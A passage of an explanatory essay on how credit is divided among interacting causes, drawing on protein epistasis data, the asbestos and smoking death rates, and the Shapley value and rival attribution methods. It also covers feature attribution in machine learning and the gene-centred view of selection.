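The effects of the three PDZ mutations are much less additive than those in the typical dataset in the reanalysis. Their average effects account for only about 14% of the variance, and pairwise interactions account for about 80%. Together, the mutations switch which ligand the protein prefers, so strong interactions among them are unsurprising.

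A protein can also have few but complicated interactions. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate a blue fluorescent protein from a red one. In the average coding, 260 terms accounted for 98% of the variance. Some of these terms involved as many as seven mutations, and a model limited to single effects and pairs accounted for only 87%. When the researchers used the blue protein as the reference, the terms they could distinguish from noise had no predictive power.

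Later work supports parts of both positions. Escobedo, Voigt and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics, energetics, and allostery in proteins with randomized cores and surfaces*, found that additive energy models with a small contribution from pairwise interactions could predict both stability and binding. In the ten large datasets covered by *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, additive effects explained most of the variance. Interactions among three or more mutations accounted for between almost none and 60% of the variance due to epistasis, and were particularly useful for predicting variants far from those already measured.

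The amount of epistasis depends on the task as well as the protein. *Higher-order epistasis drives evolutionary unpredictability toward novel antibiotic resistance* describes all 55,296 variants of a bacterial enzyme made by combining 18 mutations found in patients. When the researchers exposed the bacteria to ampicillin, an antibiotic that the enzyme already breaks down, epistasis was weak. With aztreonam, a new target for the enzyme, interactions among three or more of the same mutations were extensive. *Determinants of metal import and specificity in a bacterial transporter* likewise reports more complex epistasis for carrying manganese into a cell than earlier studies had found for protein folding, and suggests that folding and binding are unusually simple properties to measure.

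Mutation effects in proteins are therefore often close to additive when the score is stability or binding and the aim is to predict most variants reasonably well. This helps in estimating average effects, but a particular mutation may still have a different effect in a particular protein than it does on average.

### The choice of scale

Additivity also depends on the units of the score. Suppose an enzyme processes 10 molecules a second. One mutation doubles its speed, and another multiplies it by five, whether or not the first is present.

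| Mutations | Molecules per second | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1.0 |
| First only | 20 | 1.3 |
| Second only | 50 | 1.7 |
| Both | 100 | 2.0 |

Measured in molecules per second, the mutations separately add 10 and 40 to a baseline of 10, which predicts 60 for the double mutant. The actual value is 100, so the epistasis is 40. In base-10 logarithms, they add 0.3 and 0.7 to a baseline of 1, which predicts 2.0, the logarithm of 100, so the epistasis is zero. Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so effects that multiply on the first scale add on the second.

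Energy is a natural physical scale for binding. Biochemists measure the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, the concentration of ligand at which half of the binding sites are occupied. The binding energy is proportional to the logarithm of this constant. If two mutations act independently, their effects on the energy add, so their effects on the dissociation constant multiply. This is why Poelwijk and colleagues used energies for the PDZ domain.

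Jaeger and colleagues conclude that biochemists should stop treating epistasis as a discovery. In their view it is a fit residual, the error that remains when someone adds up effects that combine in some other way. Their example is an imaginary protein that switches on a gene when it detects a certain molecule. Each of three mutations changes the protein's sensitivity to the molecule and its maximum output, and none changes how the others affect these two properties. The output still shows pairwise and three-way epistasis because it doesn't increase linearly with sensitivity. For 20 mutations, a model of the mechanism would need 42 numbers (two for the starting protein and two for each mutation), compared with 1,048,576 for a complete list of interactions. Their advice is for people who study mechanisms, and they accept that epistasis in fitness is a useful idea for evolutionary biologists.

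*The genetic architecture of protein stability* (Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the scale can matter for prediction. The researchers made variants of a small protein domain by combining mutations from a set of 34, and measured the protein's abundance in cells. Most variants had at least 13 mutations. Using only earlier data on single and double mutants, a model that added effects on the energy scale explained 50% of the variance among the new variants, while one that added effects directly on the measured scale explained 32%. When the researchers fitted both models to the new variants, the difference almost vanished, at 63% and 62%. The energy scale had mainly helped with predictions far from the original data. Including pairwise interactions in the energy model raised the variance it explained from 63% to 72%.

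The researchers chose those 34 mutations because an earlier model predicted that the protein would still fold and bind with all of them. Nearly all random combinations of that many mutations would have produced unfolded proteins. The result therefore applies to mutations that were likely to be compatible.

Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson et al., 2025) uses the fact that mutants keep the same rank order in every background if epistasis comes only from a curve that always rises between hidden additive effects and the score. T-2F breaks this rule because it makes the ligand bind more weakly without the other mutations but more tightly when H372A is present. Any new scale that preserves the order of the scores will preserve this reversal, called sign epistasis, so the reversal is a property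 of the system. Some differences in the size of an effect, however, exist only on certain scales.

Looking for a scale that makes the data additive can hide real interactions. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein with four pairwise interactions and no curve in the measurement. When they fitted an additive model, the errors formed a bend that a researcher could easily have mistaken for such a curve, and correcting for it would have hidden the interactions.

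Sometimes the purpose of assigning credit determines which scale to use. The workshop owner pays wages in pounds, so finding that the logarithms of the takings were additive wouldn't help to divide the money.

### Bricks, mortar and forces

In his 1974 article *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known argument against dividing credit between interacting causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to credit so many inches of a man's height to his genes and so many to his environment.

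Lewontin objected to using analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its sources, to divide the causes of a trait. If a farmer gives every plant in a field the same fertiliser, none of the variation in height comes from fertiliser, even if all the plants would be stunted without it. If the farmer then fertilises only half of the field, fertiliser may account for most of the variation, although it affects each plant as it did before. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction instead, a record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. The table for T-2F is the same kind of record, with other mutations in place of environments.

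Interaction explains why the mortar-mixer and the bricklayer have no separate shares of the wall. But the philosopher Elliott Sober showed in his 1988 paper *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* that there is more to the problem than interaction. He compared the growth of a plant with the motion of a particle under two forces, such as gravity and an electrical force. In Newton's physics, each force contributes the acceleration it would produce alone, and these components add up to the total, so we can say how much of the acceleration is due to gravity. Genes and environment have no such components. A seed without water, air or soil doesn't grow, so there is no height we could credit to its genes.

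This remains true even if the effects are perfectly additive. Imagine four maize plants, of two varieties, with and without fertiliser.

| Variety | Height without fertiliser | Height with fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 cm | 110 cm |
| Tall | 120 cm | 130 cm |

Fertiliser adds 10 cm to both varieties, and the tall variety is 20 cm taller with or without it. Together, these effects account for the full 30 cm difference between the shortest and tallest plants, but we can't use them to divide the shortest plant's 100 cm between its genes and its surroundings. Additivity lets us divide the difference between two plants, but to divide a plant's whole height we would also need a starting point where both causes are absent and the height is zero.

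The workshop has a starting point like this, since it can open with nobody at work and earn 20 pounds. The PDZ protein has none, because a protein "without T-2F" still has an amino acid at that position in its ligand. The effect of T-2F is the difference in binding between two amino acids, so it would not be the mutation's share of the binding even if it were the same in every background.

In *Causal Efficacy and the Analysis of Variance* (2006), the philosopher Robert Northcott agreed that analysis of variance is a poor measure of how much a cause matters, but proposed another. His measure compares the actual outcome with the outcome if that cause had been at some other stated level and everything else had stayed the same. Interacting causes can have definite strengths by this measure. Without the man who mixed the mortar there would be no wall, so he made a difference of one whole wall,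 and so did the bricklayer. These differences add up to two walls when only one exists, but Northcott's measure doesn't require them to sum to the actual outcome.

The measure requires someone to choose an alternative for comparison. A farmer may get one figure for the effect of this year's fertiliser by comparing it with none and another by comparing it with last year's dose. Northcott's proposal is compatible with the arguments of Lewontin and Sober, because measuring such differences doesn't require the outcome to divide into shares, which they deny it does when parts interact.

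The claim that T-2F weakens binding by 2.21 kilocalories per mole in the otherwise unmutated protein is therefore complete and can be tested by experiment, because it specifies the change, the background and the scale. The average effect is just as definite once someone specifies the backgrounds and their weights. But the claim that T-2F is responsible for some percentage of the binding, with no background stated, has no definite meaning. Further experiments could not give it one, since all eight scores are already known.

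### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. They define the attributable fraction of a cause as the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. In a well-known example, *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) compared American asbestos workers with other men. The table gives annual lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men.

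| Group | Deaths from lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither smoked nor worked with asbestos | 11.3 |
| Worked with asbestos only | 58.4 |
| Smoked only | 122.6 |
| Smoked and worked with asbestos | 601.6 |

Suppose the groups were otherwise alike, so the differences reflect the two causes. If the men in the last row had not smoked, their death rate would have been 58.4, so smoking's attributable fraction is (601.6 − 58.4)/601.6, or about 90%. Without asbestos their rate would have been 122.6, so asbestos's fraction is about 80%, and the two fractions add up to about 170%.

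The excess comes from deaths that either change would have prevented. Asbestos alone adds 47.1 deaths to the basic rate of 11.3, and smoking alone adds 111.3. The remaining 431.9 of the 601.6 deaths, or 72%, occurred only because the two causes acted together, and both fractions include all of them.

The total can be higher still. Children with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, can't break down the amino acid phenylalanine, so a normal diet causes them severe brain damage. A special diet from birth largely prevents this. Almost all of the damage is therefore attributable to the genes, and almost all of it is also attributable to the diet, for a total of nearly 200%.

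The size of the interaction between asbestos and smoking also depends on the scale. Asbestos multiplied the death rate of non-smokers by 5.2, and smoking multiplied the rate of men who hadn't worked with asbestos by 10.8. Multiplying these figures gives about 56, close to the actual 53-fold increase for men with both exposures. The interaction is therefore very small on a logarithmic scale, but very large in numbers of deaths. A biologist might learn something from the multiplication about how the two causes produce cancer, while a health service trying to save lives would be more concerned with the number of deaths.

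An official deciding whether to spend money on helping asbestos workers stop smoking or on protecting them from dust can use the 90% and 80% figures directly, because each estimates what one measure could prevent. A court dividing compensation between a tobacco company and an employer needs shares that add up to 100%, and the four death rates don't determine those shares.

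## How do attribution methods divide the credit, and does the Shapley value settle it?

A court that must assign shares adding up to 100% needs a rule for dividing the effect the two causes had together. Game theorists have proposed many such rules, and other researchers score parts without requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total. The common methods all start from a part's marginal contributions, but differ in which backgrounds they include and how much weight they give each one.

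### Four ways to score a part

In the table, N is the set of all n parts, S is any set of parts that leaves out part i, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

| Method | Score for part i | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Added first | v(i alone) | What does the part achieve on its own? |
| Leave-one-out | v(N) − v(N without i) | What would the complete system lose without it? |
| Average effect | The mean of v(S with i) − v(S) over all 2^(n−1) sets S | What does the part add if every background is equally likely? |
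| Shapley value | The sum over all S of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)] | What does the part add if the parts arrive in a random order? |

The weight in the last row is

w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. There are n! orders in which n parts can arrive, and the top of the fraction counts the orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before part i. With three parts there are six orders. A given part comes first in two of them and last in two, and in the other two it comes second, after a different partner each time. The Shapley value therefore gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty background, 1/3 to the full one and 1/6 to each of the two in between, while the average effect gives 1/4 to each.

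Game theorists call the average effect the Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to measure voting power. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) traces the Shapley value to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral dissertation.

All four scores are special cases of a formula that *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses for a wider family of methods. The formula uses a part's mean marginal contribution when each of the other parts is switched on with probability t. This mean is the added-first score when t is 0, the average effect when t is 1/2, and the leave-one-out score when t is 1. The Shapley value is its average over all values of t from 0 to 1.

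Two small systems, each with two parts, show how attribution methods differ. The first needs both parts to work, and the second needs only one, whichever it is. A working system scores 1 and a failed one scores 0.

| System | Added first | Leave-one-out | Average effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Needs either part | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

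The leave-one-out scores in the first row add up to 2, although there is only 1 to share. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a system like this, with any number of members, to explain why a group can't simply give everyone their marginal contribution. In the second row, each part scores 0 because the other can replace it, as with the cell's two copies of a gene, but removing both would destroy the system.

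The Shapley value gives a sensible-looking half in every case, even for two systems that an engineer would want to treat in opposite ways. Removing one part lowers the score by 1 in the first system and by 0 in the second, so the Shapley value doesn't match the effect of removal in either.

The average effect and the Shapley value always agree when a system has two parts, but they can differ widely in larger systems. If a system needs all 20 of its parts, a part makes a difference only when the other 19 are present, which is one background in 524,288. Its average effect is therefore about 0.000002. Its Shapley value is 1/20, because it is added last in one out of every 20 possible orders.

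### The PDZ mutations scored four ways

The three mutations in the PDZ domain and its ligand change the binding energy from −8.17 to −8.45 kilocalories per mole, so their joint effect is −0.28, which means slightly tighter binding. The scores below are new calculations from the eight energies that Poelwijk and colleagues published. A positive score means weaker binding.

| Mutation | Added first | Leave-one-out | Average effect | Shapley value |
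|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-2F | +2.21 | −2.21 | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| H372A | +2.04 | −0.75 | +0.23 | +0.37 |
| G330T | +0.59 | −0.78 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
| Total | +4.84 | −3.74 | −0.70 | −0.28 |

T-2F changes the energy by +2.21 when it comes first, by −1.54 after H372A, by −0.12 after G330T and by −2.21 after both. The plain average of these four effects is the −0.415 from the earlier calculation, while the Shapley value is

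(2.21 + 2.21 − 1.54 − 0.12 − 2.21 − 2.21)/6 = −0.277,

with one term for each of the six orders. Only the Shapley values add up to the joint effect. (It is a coincidence that T-2F's own score also rounds to −0.28.) If the errors in the eight measurements are independent, the Shapley values have standard errors of between 0.05 and 0.07, so the disagreements between methods are mostly much too large to be noise.

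H372A shows how using a score for the wrong purpose can mislead. Its Shapley value and average effect are both positive, which suggests that it weakens binding, so a biochemist who wanted the triple mutant to bind more tightly might reverse it. But reversing it would weaken binding, changing the energy from −8.45 to −7.70, as the leave-one-out score of −0.75 correctly predicts.

### Shapley's axioms

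Shapley didn't begin with the formula. He listed conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one method meets them all. In Serrano's version there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two parts that contribute the same amount to every background get equal shares.
- Dummy: a part that adds nothing to any background gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, a part's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

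If the workshop kept separate accounts for chairs and tables, additivity would require each person's total pay to be the same whether the accounts were divided separately or combined first.

The proof that these conditions leave only one method works by splitting the system into simpler ones. The carpenter alone is worth 40 pounds, the painter alone 10 and their interaction another 40, so the workshop is equivalent to three imaginary businesses:

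| Who is at work | Business 1: needs the carpenter | Business 2: needs the painter | Business 3: needs both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter only | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Painter only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 40 | 10 | 40 | 90 |

The painter adds nothing to Business 1, so by the dummy axiom the painter gets nothing from it, and by efficiency the carpenter gets all 40 pounds. Likewise, the painter gets all 10 pounds from Business 2. In Business 3 the two are interchangeable, because neither earns anything without the other. Symmetry requires equal shares and efficiency requires shares that add up to 40, so each gets 20. By additivity, the carpenter gets 40 + 20 = 60 pounds and the painter 10 + 20 = 30, which is the only division the axioms allow.

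The same argument works for any number of parts. Every possible v splits in exactly one way into terms, one for each non-empty set of parts, and each term adds a fixed amount to the score only when its whole set is present. These amounts are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. A set's dividend is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. The axioms then require each dividend to be split equally among the members of its set. The last step of the proof is to check that the random-order formula meets all four conditions.

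Dividends also make the four methods easy to compare. Suppose k parts form a set with a dividend of 1.

| Method | Each member's share | Total for the set if k = 2 | Total for the set if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added first | 1 if k = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average effect | 1/2^(k−1) | 1 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1 | 1 |

If a system has no interactions among three or more parts, each part's average effect equals its Shapley value, so the average effects add up to v(N). The PDZ mutations have a three-way dividend of 1.66. Each mutation's Shapley value includes a third of this dividend and its average effect includes a quarter, so every Shapley value in the PDZ table is 0.14 higher than the average effect beside it.

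### What the sum requirement does

The average effect, leave-one-out and added-first scores all satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity. The Shapley value does too, but it is the only one of the four that also satisfies efficiency. The staircase lamp with three switches illustrates the effect of requiring efficiency.

With every switch down, the lamp is off. Moving a given switch up changes the score by +1 if it moves first, by −1 if it moves second and by +1 if it moves third. Its average effect is 0, as before, because two of its four backgrounds have exactly one other switch up. But the switch is equally likely to move first, second or third, so its Shapley value is

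(1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3.

When all three switches are up, the lamp is on, so the total credit to share is 1. The switches are identical, so each must get a third.

If a fourth switch that works the same way is added and all four are up, the lamp is off, so the total is 0 and every switch gets 0. Moving any switch still changes the lamp every time. The Shapley values of the original three switches fell from 1/3 to 0 only because the total fell. Zero is correct for dividing a prize that depends on the lamp, since there is no prize to divide, but neither 1/3 nor 0 helps someone find out whether a switch works.

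### Is equal sharing more than a convention?

Shapley's theorem settles how to divide the credit for anyone who accepts all four axioms. Additivity is the hardest to defend as fair. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least ethical content, included mainly because it simplifies the calculation.

Li and colleagues found a case in which additivity leads to a bad ranking. They constructed two systems of four parts and ranked the parts in each by Shapley value. In both, adding the parts in ranked order and summing the scores after each step gave the highest possible total. They then combined the two systems by adding their scores. The Shapley values also added up, as the axiom requires, but the ranking they produced for the combined system gave the lowest possible total.

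Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it can be justified without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with the condition that a part's share must not fall if none of its marginal contributions falls. This implies that the share depends only on the part's own marginal contributions. He proved that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all three conditions.

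His argument also applies to the workshop. The painter adds 10 pounds to an empty workshop and 50 when the carpenter is there. Cancelling Business 1 changes neither figure, so it can't change the painter's share. That leaves Businesses 2 and 3, worth 50 pounds together. Cancelling Business 2 as well wouldn't change the carpenter's marginal contributions, so the carpenter must get as much of the 50 as from Business 3 alone, which is 20. The painter gets the other 30, which leaves the carpenter 60 of the original 90.

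This is a strong reply to critics of additivity. If a method shares out the whole total, treats interchangeable parts equally and still disagrees with the Shapley value, it must let a part's share depend on something other than what that part adds. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) includes one such method, equal division, as a rival rule. Equal division would give the painter 45 pounds and would pay the painter more whenever the carpenter's solo work improved.

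Young's theorem still relies on symmetry, however, which splits the joint 40 pounds equally. The carpenter and the painter are interchangeable in Business 3 only because v includes the takings but not other information about them, such as their hours. If the painter spends ten hours on a chair and the carpenter two, the split is still equal, which may seem unfair to both the painter and the owner.

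*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of alternatives that also share out the full total. One family splits each dividend using weights that need not be equal. For example, splitting the joint 40 pounds in proportion to what each person earns alone gives the carpenter 72 pounds in all and the painter 18. The other family keeps the random arrivals but makes some orders more likely. If the carpenter always arrives first, the carpenter gets 40 pounds and the painter 50.

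Unequal weights can be reasonable when there is a reason for them outside v, such as knowing that one part always acts before another. Without such a reason, equal weights avoid favouring any part arbitrarily, so equal sharing is a good default. But it is still a convention for dividing a synergy, and no measurement of the synergy could confirm it.

In some cases the random order has a natural meaning. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which a bill needs 51 votes. Two large parties have 48 seats each, and four small ones have one seat each. If the parties join a coalition in random order, a party's Shapley value is the chance that it brings the coalition to 51 votes. This is 0.3 for each large party and 0.1 for each small one. Each small party has 10% of the power with 1% of the seats, because the large parties compete for its vote.

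Besides fairness, a group might want a division that gives nobody a reason to leave. Suppose a business earns 60 pounds if it has a painter and at least one of two carpenters. The Shapley value gives the painter 40 pounds and each carpenter 10. But the painter and one carpenter, who get 50 between them, could leave and earn 60 on their own. The only division that gives no group a reason to leave pays the painter all 60 pounds. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) notes, the Shapley value always belongs to the core if no dividend is negative, which is true of the original workshop. Here the three people together have a dividend of −60 because the second carpenter is redundant. Anyone worried about people leaving may reasonably prefer the core, though in some systems it is empty.

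### What counts as the score, and what counts as absent

All of Shapley's axioms apply to a v that someone has already chosen. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that no method of division can correct a badly chosen v.

Even the starting point matters. Suppose a laboratory's standard PDZ protein already carried H372A, so that the third possible change was to restore the original amino acid. The laboratory would measure the same eight energies. But T-2F's effect when it came first would now be −1.54, its effect when it came last would be −0.12, and its effects in between would be −2.21 and +2.21. Its Shapley value would be

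(−1.54 − 0.12)/3 + (2.21 − 2.21)/6 = −0.55,

twice the earlier figure. Its average effect would still be −0.415, because the average effect weights every background equally and so doesn't depend on which one the laboratory calls the start.

The choice is harder in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. The parts are the model's inputs, called features, and most models can't run with one missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the view that how to define an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

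Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give an example in which a model predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. To calculate v for education alone, an analyst has to fill in the other two features somehow. There are at least three options:

| Version | How the analyst fills in age and seniority |
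|---|---|
| Marginal | Draws them from the whole workforce, whatever the employee's education |
| Conditional | Draws them from employees with the same education |
| Causal | Lets seniority respond to education, but leaves age as it would have been |

The marginal version omits education's effect on seniority. The conditional version includes that effect, but it also shifts the employee's age, even though granting someone a degree doesn't make them older. Sarpong and Commey note that the first two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent.

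An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. A formula outputs X₁ + X₂, where the two variables are independent and have equal variance. A third variable, X₃, isn't in the formula but has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. Let v(S) be the proportion of the output's variance that someone could predict from the variables in S. X₃ alone predicts 32%. It adds that 32% if it is added before X₁ and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 16%. X₁ gets 34% and X₂ gets 50%.

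Giving 16% to X₃, a variable the formula never uses, is reasonable if the question is which measurements help to predict the output, since X₃ helps when X₁ is unavailable. It would be wrong if the question were which variables the output depends on, because setting X₃ by hand would not change the output. If v were based on such tests, X₃ would be a dummy and get zero.

Some critics conclude that the method itself is unsound. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is logically irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because the calculation includes sets of features that should not count. These results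 show that Shapley values don't always measure logical relevance, but they don't contradict Shapley's theorem, which is not about logical relevance.

Defenders of the Shapley value can answer the problem of absence with do-Shapley values, which use the causal version and are named for the "do" that marks an intervention in causal notation. Here v(S) is the expected outcome when an intervention sets the variables in S to their actual values and everything else follows from its usual causes. Under this definition, the employee's degree can affect seniority but not age.

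This gives absence a clear meaning but requires more information. Parafita and colleagues assume the analyst already knows which variables affect which, and that the data identify the effect of every intervention. Two analysts who disagree about the causes will still get different scores. The difficulty largely disappears when an experimenter can intervene directly, as a biochemist can by making each mutant. Even then, someone has to choose what replaces each part.

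### One set of scores for many systems

A system of n parts has 2^n − 1 scores relative to its starting point, one for each non-empty combination of parts. Any attribution method of this kind reduces them to n numbers, one per part. With ten parts, 1,023 scores become ten Shapley values, so many different systems must share the same values. Even with two parts, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for a system that needs both parts, a system that works with either one, and an additive system in which each part contributes a half.

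Li and colleagues proved that Shapley values can't reliably identify the best order in which to add three or more parts, however precisely someone calculates them. They divided the possible orders into groups, then showed that any system's scores can be altered to move the best order into any chosen group while every Shapley value stays the same.

They blamed additivity (strictly, a slightly stronger condition called linearity) and looked for methods without it. Their approach fits an additive model to all the system's scores and uses the fitted effects as credit. Minimizing the squared errors gives exactly the average effects. Minimizing the fifth powers instead, which penalizes large errors more, gives a new nonlinear method. The researchers used each method to rank the features of prediction models for 12 datasets, and preferred rankings in which the prediction rose soonest as they added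 features in order. The fifth-power method beat the average effect and ten variants of the Shapley value on eight datasets, sometimes narrowly.

This is evidence that the Shapley value isn't the best tool for ranking parts. But nonlinear methods may still have the same underlying problem, because they also compress 2^n − 1 numbers into n, and no single method came first on every dataset.

A more direct remedy is to report interactions as well. An interaction index for two parts, i and j, extends the earlier formula for epistasis to any background S:

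v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

The Shapley interaction index averages this over backgrounds, with the parts arriving in random order and i and j arriving together as one unit. It is +1 for a system that needs both parts, −1 for one that works with either one, and 0 for the additive system, so it distinguishes three cases that the Shapley values could not.

For the PDZ mutations, the index is −2.92 for T-2F and H372A, −1.50 for T-2F and G330T, and +0.13 for H372A and G330T. The −2.92 means that T-2F and H372A together make binding much tighter than their separate effects would predict. This is why a biochemist should not reverse H372A when the ligand carries T-2F, and H372A's own Shapley value does not show it.

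Indices for pairs may still not be enough. In the lamp with three switches, the interaction between any two is −2 when the third is down and +2 when it is up, so the index is 0 for every pair. Only the three-way interaction, which is 4, shows how the lamp works. An analyst can add indices for larger groups, but the full set has as many numbers as the original table of scores. Interaction indices are therefore most useful when a few small groups account for most of the interaction.

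### The cost of exact scores

For a system of n parts, added-first and leave-one-out scores each need n + 1 runs. An exact Shapley value or average effect can need all 2^n runs. With 20 parts and one minute per run, that would take about two years.

Sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed. The analyst picks an order at random, adds the parts one by one and records how much each changes the score. With 20 parts, each order needs only 19 runs beyond the two with no parts and all parts, and it gives one marginal contribution for every part. A thousand orders would take about 13 days. If a part's marginal contribution typically varies by 1 point between orders, the resulting estimate of its Shapley value would typically be off by about 0.03 points. The contributions within each order add up to v(N), so the estimated shares do too.

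An analyst who knows which variables in a system affect which others can sometimes avoid sampling. Suppose 20 variables form a chain in which each affects the outcome only through the next. If someone sets several of them, only the one nearest the outcome matters, because it blocks the influence of the others. The 1,048,576 possible combinations of variables to set therefore produce only 21 different scores, including the score with nothing set. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm that finds such groups of equivalent interventions and calculates exact do-Shapley values from one run per group, described in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. The same approach works for Banzhaf values and interaction indices.

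How many runs can be skipped depends on how the variables affect one another and the outcome. If every variable affects the outcome directly, no two sets are equivalent and all 2^n runs are still necessary. But Witter and colleagues also proved that if existing data identify the effect of setting each variable alone, they identify the effect of every combination, so an analyst relying on those data doesn't have to check each combination separately.

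The amount of computation the Shapley value requires is thus the weakest objection to it, because sampling usually gives a good estimate. But even a precise estimate doesn't help someone who needs a different quantity.

### Choosing a method for the purpose

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that Shapley values solve a game-theory problem that doesn't match their proposed uses in explaining models. The other methods can also be judged by whether the problem they solve matches their intended use. For many practical decisions, the simplest score is the right one.

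The leave-one-out score is the one to use when removing one part from a system that will otherwise stay the same. Without the painter, the workshop owner would lose 50 pounds a day, whatever the painter's fair share is. To remove two parts, the owner needs the system's score with both missing, because leave-one-out scores can't simply be added together when parts interact. If the part will go into many different systems, as a mutation might, its average effect across them is more useful, preferably weighted by how often each system will occur.

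Repair calls for measuring each replacement against a different background, the broken system as it stands. A mechanic replaces one suspect part and sees whether the machine starts. If the machine needs all its parts and two are broken, replacing any one part scores zero. Shapley values for the replacements would correctly identify both faults, giving each broken part half the credit and the sound parts none. But calculating them would require testing the two replacements together, which would already fix the machine.

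The Shapley value works best when there is a total to divide and the shares must add up to it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, use it to explain changes in business statistics. In their example, an online service has two data centres. The first raised its success rate from 80% to 90% and the second from 50% to 55%. Yet the overall rate fell from 71.4% to 66.7%, because the less reliable centre went from handling 20 of 70 requests to 100 of 150.

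One can treat the better rates and the new mix of traffic as two parts. The better rates add 8.6 percentage points with the old mix and 6.7 with the new one, so their Shapley value is +7.6. The new mix lowers the overall rate by 11.4 points with the old success rates and by 13.3 with the new ones, so its Shapley value is −12.4. The two values add up to the whole fall of 4.8 points, whereas the added-first scores and the leave-one-out scores do not.

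The court with the asbestos case could do the same. Men with both exposures had 590.3 more deaths per 100,000 than men with neither. The Shapley value adds half of the 431.9 joint deaths to the number that each cause produces alone, which attributes 55% of the excess to smoking and 45% to asbestos. Dividing the joint deaths in proportion to the separate effects would attribute 70% to smoking and 30% to asbestos. Both divisions fit the death rates perfectly, so the court would have to choose on other grounds, such as what the tobacco company and the employer each knew about the danger.

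## How can natural selection favour good genes when it acts on whole organisms?

An organism survives and reproduces, or fails to, with its whole set of genes (about 20,000 in a human), and natural selection doesn't divide the credit among them. Yet over many generations, helpful versions, or variants, of genes tend to become more common and harmful ones rarer, much as if each had been scored separately. This can happen because the same variant appears in many organisms, alongside a different mix of other variants in each.

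### Dawkins's rowers

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins compared genes to rowers. A coach wants to find the best rowers but can judge only whole boats, so he shuffles the candidates into new crews and races them again and again. A strong rower sometimes loses because of weak crewmates or a bad wind. Over many races, though, strong rowers are in winning boats more often than weak rowers are.

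The coach doesn't need to keep records. *Non-technical explanation of the breakdown of Neo-Darwinian — Gene Centered view* (Bar-Yam, 2016) describes a version in which the winning rowers go back into the pool and copies of them replace the losers. Strong rowers then become more common. A boat corresponds to an organism, a rower to a gene variant and the pool to all the variants in the population.

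Rewarding every rower in a winning boat works better than Friedberg's similar scheme for programs, because a strong rower makes almost any boat a little faster, while an instruction may achieve nothing unless the right other instructions accompany it.

### Fisher's average effect

Ronald Fisher had worked out the mathematics by 1930. In his theory, the change in a variant's frequency depends on its average effect on fitness, meaning an organism's expected contribution to the next generation. Fisher's average gives more weight to backgrounds that are more common in the population, unlike the average effect described earlier, which counts every background equally.

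Suppose a species has two genes, one with variants A and a, the other with variants B and b. Each organism carries one variant of each gene. Among 1,000 young, 50% carry A and 60% carry B, in random combinations.

| Variants | Young | Chance of survival | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| A and b | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| a and B | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| a and b | 200 | 50% | 100 |

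A raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in organisms with B and lowers it by 10 points in organisms with b. Its average effect in this population is

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points.

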